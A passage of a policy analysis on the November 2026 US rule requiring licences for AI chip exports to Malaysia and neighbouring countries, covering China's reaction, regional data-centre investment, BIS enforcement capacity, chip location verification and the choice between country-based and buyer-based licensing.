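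China has carried out other threats. In August 2026 it responded to restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security with several measures at once. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) lists tighter controls on drone parts sent to the United States, a national-security investigation into imported printers and copiers, and penalties on six American entities. The ministry called this response restrained and promised more measures if the United States imposed new restrictions. China's milder behaviour in November may have more to do with timing than with any change of mind about chip controls.

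### The timing of the November rule

BIS announced the rule just as Trump was leaving for Asia, so Anwar could complain to him in person in Manila that week. Trump then met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The meeting was outwardly friendly despite the rule. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a brief hug, an hour of talks and warm words from both presidents, and notes that Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader. But the summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

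The domestic pressure over Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's resignation explains the timing better than the theory that the White House wanted something to trade with Xi. If it did, it got no public return. Waiting another week for the summit to pass would have been easier diplomatically, but would have given Chinese companies more time to sign rental contracts.

Several deadlines now fall close together:

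| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce between the United States and China ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the chip rule close |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of its ban on metal exports ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving large Chinese customers must have licences |

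China has a reason to wait until it knows whether the truce will continue and how BIS treats the first licence applications. If BIS refuses most of them, Chinese companies will lose computing power they now use, and the ministry will be under more pressure to act.

### What the region could lose

Malaysia has the most at stake in South-East Asia. AsiaOne puts investment in its data-centre industry since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Much of that is in the state of Johor. The research firm DC Byte estimated that data-centre capacity there grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 in 2024, including sites under construction. By mid-2025 the state had approved 42 projects worth more than $40 billion.

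Much of this investment is American. Amazon has announced plans to spend about $6.2 billion in Malaysia, Oracle $6.5 billion and Microsoft $2.2 billion, and Anwar cites a $15 billion project by Google. These add up to almost $30 billion, though the plans cover different periods and companies don't always spend what they announce. All four companies qualify for the exemption for American-owned buyers.

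Malaysian companies are more exposed. YTL Power, for example, announced a $4.3 billion project with Nvidia in 2023 to build AI data centres, including one in Johor. Suppliers now need a licence to send YTL more chips. Operators with large Chinese tenants could lose new supplies and existing business.

So far, the clearest economic effects are on share prices. The larger ones are forecasts:

| Effect | Observed or predicted | Evidence |
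|---|---|---|
| Lower share prices for Malaysian data-centre companies | Observed | Falls on 17 November 2026 |
| Less demand for AI computing in South-East Asia | Predicted | Ong Kian Ming, former Malaysian deputy trade minister |
| Slower growth of Malaysia's data-centre industry | Predicted | Analysts cited by AsiaOne |
| An end to the regional data-centre boom | Predicted as a possibility | Garekar |
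| Fewer chips passing through Singapore | Predicted | Lawrence Wong |

The largest reported fall was at MN Holdings, which builds electrical infrastructure for data centres. Its shares dropped by as much as 19.35% during the first full day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The drop reflects investors' fears and isn't evidence that anyone had cancelled a data centre.

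Ong's forecast, which according to 박 also covered Thailand and Indonesia, is plausible, but Bloomberg published his comments on 13 November, before anyone outside the government could read the final rule. He may not have known that the rule would exempt American-owned buyers or allow small amounts of renting to Chinese companies.

Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, goes further and says the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's boom. This seems too pessimistic if the American companies carry out their plans. By the New York Times count, companies with Chinese ties built about a third of the region's large data centres, so most of the data centres probably don't depend on Chinese customers. But that third could include many of the largest users of AI chips, so the loss of computing demand might be greater than the number of data centres implies.

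Chinese customers might also stay in Malaysia and use Chinese processors. The Malaysian government has learned to be careful about those processors. In May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, a week after BIS warned the world against using them. White House AI adviser David Sacks drew attention to this, and her office withdrew her remarks within a day.

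## Can licences by destination stop diversion?

Licences by destination can reduce diversion but can't stop it. They let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) review a buyer before the chips leave, and they make it easier to prosecute a buyer who breaks the terms. But BIS checks very few buyers in person, and a smuggler can lie on the application, skip it or order through another country. The Texas company Hao Global got H100s into China although every such export already needed a licence.

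### What a licence adds

Suppose a Malaysian trader with no Chinese parent had ordered 100 H100 servers in 2025. The American seller would not have needed a licence. If the trader had then sent the servers to Shenzhen, it would have broken American law, but investigators would first have had to discover the shipment, and the seller could have said it had not known.

If the trader places the same order now, the seller has to name the end user, and BIS can attach conditions to the licence, such as keeping the servers at one address or letting American officials inspect them. If the licence specified an address, moving the servers to a warehouse across town would be a violation, which investigators could prove without tracing anything to China. Lying on the application is an offence too. Offenders face up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction.

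Other departments also see the application and may know something about the buyer that BIS doesn't. They have 30 days to make a recommendation, and committees settle disagreements, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. But GAO found in 2025 that BIS had changed or removed licence conditions without consulting these departments. BIS said the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

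All this depends on truthful applications. Singapore's prosecutors allege that Aperia's executives told server makers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Someone willing to mislead a supplier that way could tell BIS the same thing. But a licence application would at least have given BIS a name and a quantity to check before delivery.

### How many buyers BIS can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 560 for each pre-shipment check. These figures cover everything BIS licenses, and the report gives no separate count of checks that concerned AI chips.

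Export control officers, whom BIS posts to American embassies and consulates, made about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 of them in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That is about 135 checks per officer a year. The same officers may also have to check goods such as aircraft parts and rifles. GAO's *Export Controls* found that staffing gaps, limited training and possibly conflicting duties had hampered the Commerce Department's checks on exported firearms.

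BIS has since expanded and wants to expand much further:

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for the whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget for enforcement | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The agency's totals come from Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The enforcement figures come from Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of BIS. Some of the positions may be vacant. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* puts the request for the whole agency at 1,077 positions.

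Kessler told Congress that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The number of checks supports him, though he was asking for money. Congress had given BIS much less than the $303 million the administration requested for 2026. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's argument that new agents would pay for themselves through fines.

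Little of the new money would speed up licensing. The request includes 38 licensing-side positions for engineers and technical experts, but Kessler said they would support enforcement cases. BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

Even with more officers, checks would still need help from the buyer and the host government. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) put an Indian company, AR Sales, on the Entity List for diverting or trying to divert goods to Russia. The bureau said the company's evasive behaviour had prevented end-use checks or made them inaccurate. Malaysian officials want to record Nvidia's data-centre customers in a public registry and then watch whether the equipment leaves, according to The Business Times'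 *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* (2026), but they can't start without the customers' names.

### Waiting times and the new workload

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, within the general legal limit of 90 days.

Senator Elizabeth Warren blames the agency's present leaders for the delays. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she compares the 62 days with 38 in 2023 and says that the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20% of its staff. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the increase came under President Biden. BIS also had to cope with a 43-day government shutdown in 2025.

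The average may make BIS look faster than it is, because it leaves out pending applications. Chip companies waited an average of 76 days for licences to export to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey by a group representing American companies, found that some applications had been pending for one to two years. The industry and the council both want faster approvals, and companies with bad experiences may be more likely to answer a survey.

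The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected about 200 more applications a year when it added more than 40 countries in 2023. In January 2026 it expected 100 more from its new policy on H200s for China. As a rough illustration of what the November 2026 rule might add, suppose each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects needed two licences a year, and the other four countries together needed the same number as Malaysia. That would be 468 applications a year, about 1.5% of BIS's annual total.

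BIS can process that many forms, but checking them would be harder. To visit every applicant before shipment, officers would have to make almost nine times as many such visits as they made for all goods in 2025. BIS must also deal with applications from data centres that already serve large Chinese customers. Someone also has to read the monthly reports on sales to American-owned buyers, or the reports will be useful only after an investigation has begun.

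Delays also affect honest buyers. Analysts quoted in *‘Chilling effect’* (Young, 2026) expect data-centre investment in South-East Asia to slow while investors wait for clarity on licensing.

### Asking the chip where it is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would give BIS another source of information by requiring a mechanism for verifying whether someone has diverted exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip.

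Location signals rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 2 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. It could be in Johor, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

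A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. Legitimate connections can also be slow, however. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in either city, so BIS would need servers close to the data centres and would have to allow for bad connections. The method also fails if someone extracts the key from the chip or keeps the chip offline. If a chip didn't reply, BIS would at least know which buyer to visit.

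Even a perfect location check would not detect that a chip is being rented to someone in another country. If a Shenzhen company rents a chip in Johor, the check will correctly place the chip in Johor.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. In December 2025 Reuters had reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location from such delays. Customers could choose whether to install it, so smugglers could presumably avoid being tracked by leaving it off.

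Nvidia has also argued that building hidden controls into chips would make them less secure and damage trust in American technology. This objection is stronger against a remote off switch than against a signed reply. But foreign buyers may not care about the difference, and in 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking in its H20 chip.

The bill itself may allow weak checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" inspections instead of location signals, and it would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, points out that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can rearrange its servers in time. Nothing in the quoted text would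 stop the department from making unannounced visits, so the strength of the checks would depend largely on how it used its power.

Negotiators have since put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding a group of chip bills to it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the text includes the act, though the wording may differ from the March version. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill before the act could become law, but Congress almost always passes the annual bill.

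BIS could try the technology without waiting for Congress. Senator Cotton has suggested that American officials and companies test anti-diversion software on chips sent to Malaysia. BIS could make such a test a condition of export licences for Malaysia, which it could not easily have done before November.

### Screening, permits and penalties

The other proposals and recent measures have different blind spots:

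| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Location signals | A connected chip far from its approved site | Remote use, disconnected chips and older chips without the feature |
| Inspections | Missing servers, or servers whose serial numbers don't match | Servers that leave after the visit |
| Customer screening | A Chinese parent, or an order too large for the buyer's power supply | Hidden owners and false contracts |
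| Host-country export permits | Mislabelled servers that customs officers open | Renting, and boxes that nobody opens |

The chip sellers and data centres that must now screen their customers already know things BIS would have to ask about, such as delivery dates and technical support requests. But they lose money if they turn a customer away. Aperia was an official Nvidia partner, so belonging to a supplier's partner programme does not prove that a company is honest.

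Malaysia's permits apply when servers leave the country, a step that sellers can't see. The two seizures in 2026 show that officers can find falsely labelled servers, but not how many they miss. If BIS told Malaysian customs which serial numbers it had licensed, officers could check whether a server at the airport was supposed to be in a data centre in Johor.

Penalties may persuade companies to look harder for diversion or report their own mistakes, but penalties alone do not uncover it. BIS says total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. One case can distort such totals. Cadence Design Systems, which sold chip-design software to listed Chinese companies, paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025.

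Fines work best on companies like Cadence, which have money and want to keep selling from the United States. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur may have no assets and no plan to stay in business for another year. BIS can put it on the Entity List, but Warren's letter says BIS added no one to the list between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026. In November the government blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and several companies linked to Megaspeed, after the Nvidia scandal had made them well known.

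### Does diversion move to the next country?

Critics of country lists argue that smugglers move to countries the controls don't cover. The known cases fit this argument but can't show that smuggling moved. After BIS extended the controls to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, most of the chips in those cases allegedly went through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where most buyers didn't need a licence. But these countries were already trading hubs with growing data-centre industries, so smugglers might have used them anyway, and no one has comparable figures for smuggling through the Gulf before 2023.

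Trade with Russia provides better evidence. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), the economists Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose after the sanctions of 2022, particularly for sanctioned goods. The extra trade replaced only a small part of the direct imports Russia had lost. Chips are easier to move than most of those goods because a few lorries can carry servers worth tens of millions of dollars.

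Defenders of the controls can accept that some smuggling will move to other countries. A smuggler who leaves Malaysia has to find and pay new freight agents and a new front company, and needs a country where a large order looks normal. If a trader in Brunei ordered 5,000 AI servers, the supplier should wonder where they would go. The same order from India or Japan would attract much less attention, so diversion is more likely to grow there.

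It might not even leave Malaysia, if smugglers use American companies to claim the exemption from the new requirement.

Trade records may eventually show whether smuggling fell or moved. China has recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia has recorded as exports to China. If that gap shrinks in 2027 and a similar one opens for India or the Philippines, smuggling has probably moved there. If it shrinks and no other gap opens, the licences may have worked, though smugglers could also have found a better way to hide their shipments.

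### Do the controls help Huawei?

The argument that restrictions push buyers towards Huawei is partly about buyers in China and partly about those in countries such as Malaysia.

Beijing is driving much of China's move away from American chips, and has held back H200s that the United States had licensed. Lifting every American restriction would not necessarily change that. Chinese companies still rely heavily on Nvidia's hardware. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide 46% of the computing power these companies use. If they lost all of that, they would need about 85% more computing power from their other sources to replace it.

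Huawei would struggle to fill such a gap soon. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 12,500, so the year's output would equal about 470,000 H100s. BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China in six months. In December 2025 Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's chips would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's that year, and a smaller share in 2026 and 2027. McGuire supports the controls, but Huawei's own production plans also point to a shortage.

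Buyers in Malaysia are unlikely to rush to Huawei for now. Huawei doesn't have enough chips for its Chinese customers, so it has little to sell abroad except where the Chinese government wants to send a political message.

The more serious worry is that the controls will help Huawei compete in the long term. Every Chinese developer who can't get Nvidia's chips has a reason to adapt software to Huawei's, and the money they spend on Huawei's chips pays for better ones. If Huawei later has chips to spare, a Malaysian operator that has waited months for American licences might consider buying them. BIS can reduce this risk by deciding quickly on applications from ordinary buyers.

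### Selling to China while restricting Malaysia

It looks inconsistent to license H200s for Tencent while making a Malaysian family company apply for a licence to buy the same chip. Malaysian officials have an obvious complaint, because Washington wants them to stop chips from reaching a country to which it allows chip sales itself.

BIS can reply that it requires a licence in both places. The Malaysian company can probably expect easier approval, and it can apply for Blackwell chips, for which BIS presumes denial in China. The January rule also limits how many H200s a seller may send to China and requires checks on the hardware and the customers, and smuggled chips avoid all of these conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes the official case for selling H200s to China, which is that the sales "will strengthen the American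 technology ecosystem".

The volume cap makes controls on exports to Malaysia more important, because it counts only exports that sellers declare. If Chinese companies could buy more H200s through Kuala Lumpur, the cap would do very little to limit how many they get.

This reply works well for Blackwell. It is weaker for the H200, because BIS has approved so many for China that a few thousand more through Malaysia would make little difference to China's total. They could still matter if they went to a military laboratory that would never get a licence. But that is a reason to check who the user is, and a small laboratory could also rent chips from a licensed Chinese company if the company's screening failed.

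The direct sales do more harm to cooperation. BIS needs help from customs officers in Penang, who may reasonably ask why Malaysia should spend money looking for chips that Tencent can buy legally.

### Should BIS judge the country or the buyer?

Businesses would generally prefer BIS to judge each buyer by its owners and security. Debets (2026), in *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, argues that companies that improve their compliance now will have a head start in becoming trusted traders. A country-wide rule gives them less credit for this, since a company with good records needs the same licence as a shell company.

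BIS already uses ownership in the headquarters test and the American exemption, and it uses a list of approved recipients for the UAE. But ownership is a poor indicator of security. Hao Global was an American company, and a Chinese carmaker's office in Germany may have no interest in smuggling.

These examples show how the approaches differ:

| Buyer | Rule based on country | Rule based on ownership | Rule based on security |
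|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bank that allows inspections | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| American-owned shell company in Johor | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| Chinese carmaker's office in Germany | No licence | Licence | Depends on its records |
| Japanese trader who secretly sells to China | No licence | No licence | Licence, if an inspection reveals the sales |

Judging each operator's security would give the most sensible licensing decisions but require the most inspectors. BIS would have to examine each operator, then return to see whether anything had changed. Two visits a year to each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects would mean 234 checks, about an eighth of the number BIS made worldwide in 2025. This is feasible for large data centres if Congress pays for the extra officers, but it would be wasteful for a university that wants ten servers, since a purchase limit and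 a location check might be enough.

A country rule takes less work to enforce because the applicant has to come to BIS. It also covers new shell companies, which a list of suspicious buyers would miss. A country requirement may therefore work best as a default, with exemptions for data-centre operators that accept inspections and disclose their tenants. BIS created a similar programme for pre-approved data centres in 2024, but the AI Diffusion Rule replaced it before it had much chance to work.

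The country would still matter under such a system, because some governments share customs records and let American officials inspect servers, while others don't. BIS can't verify even an excellent data centre if its officers can't get in. If BIS treated countries according to how much they cooperate, Malaysia and Singapore would know what to do to get off the list.
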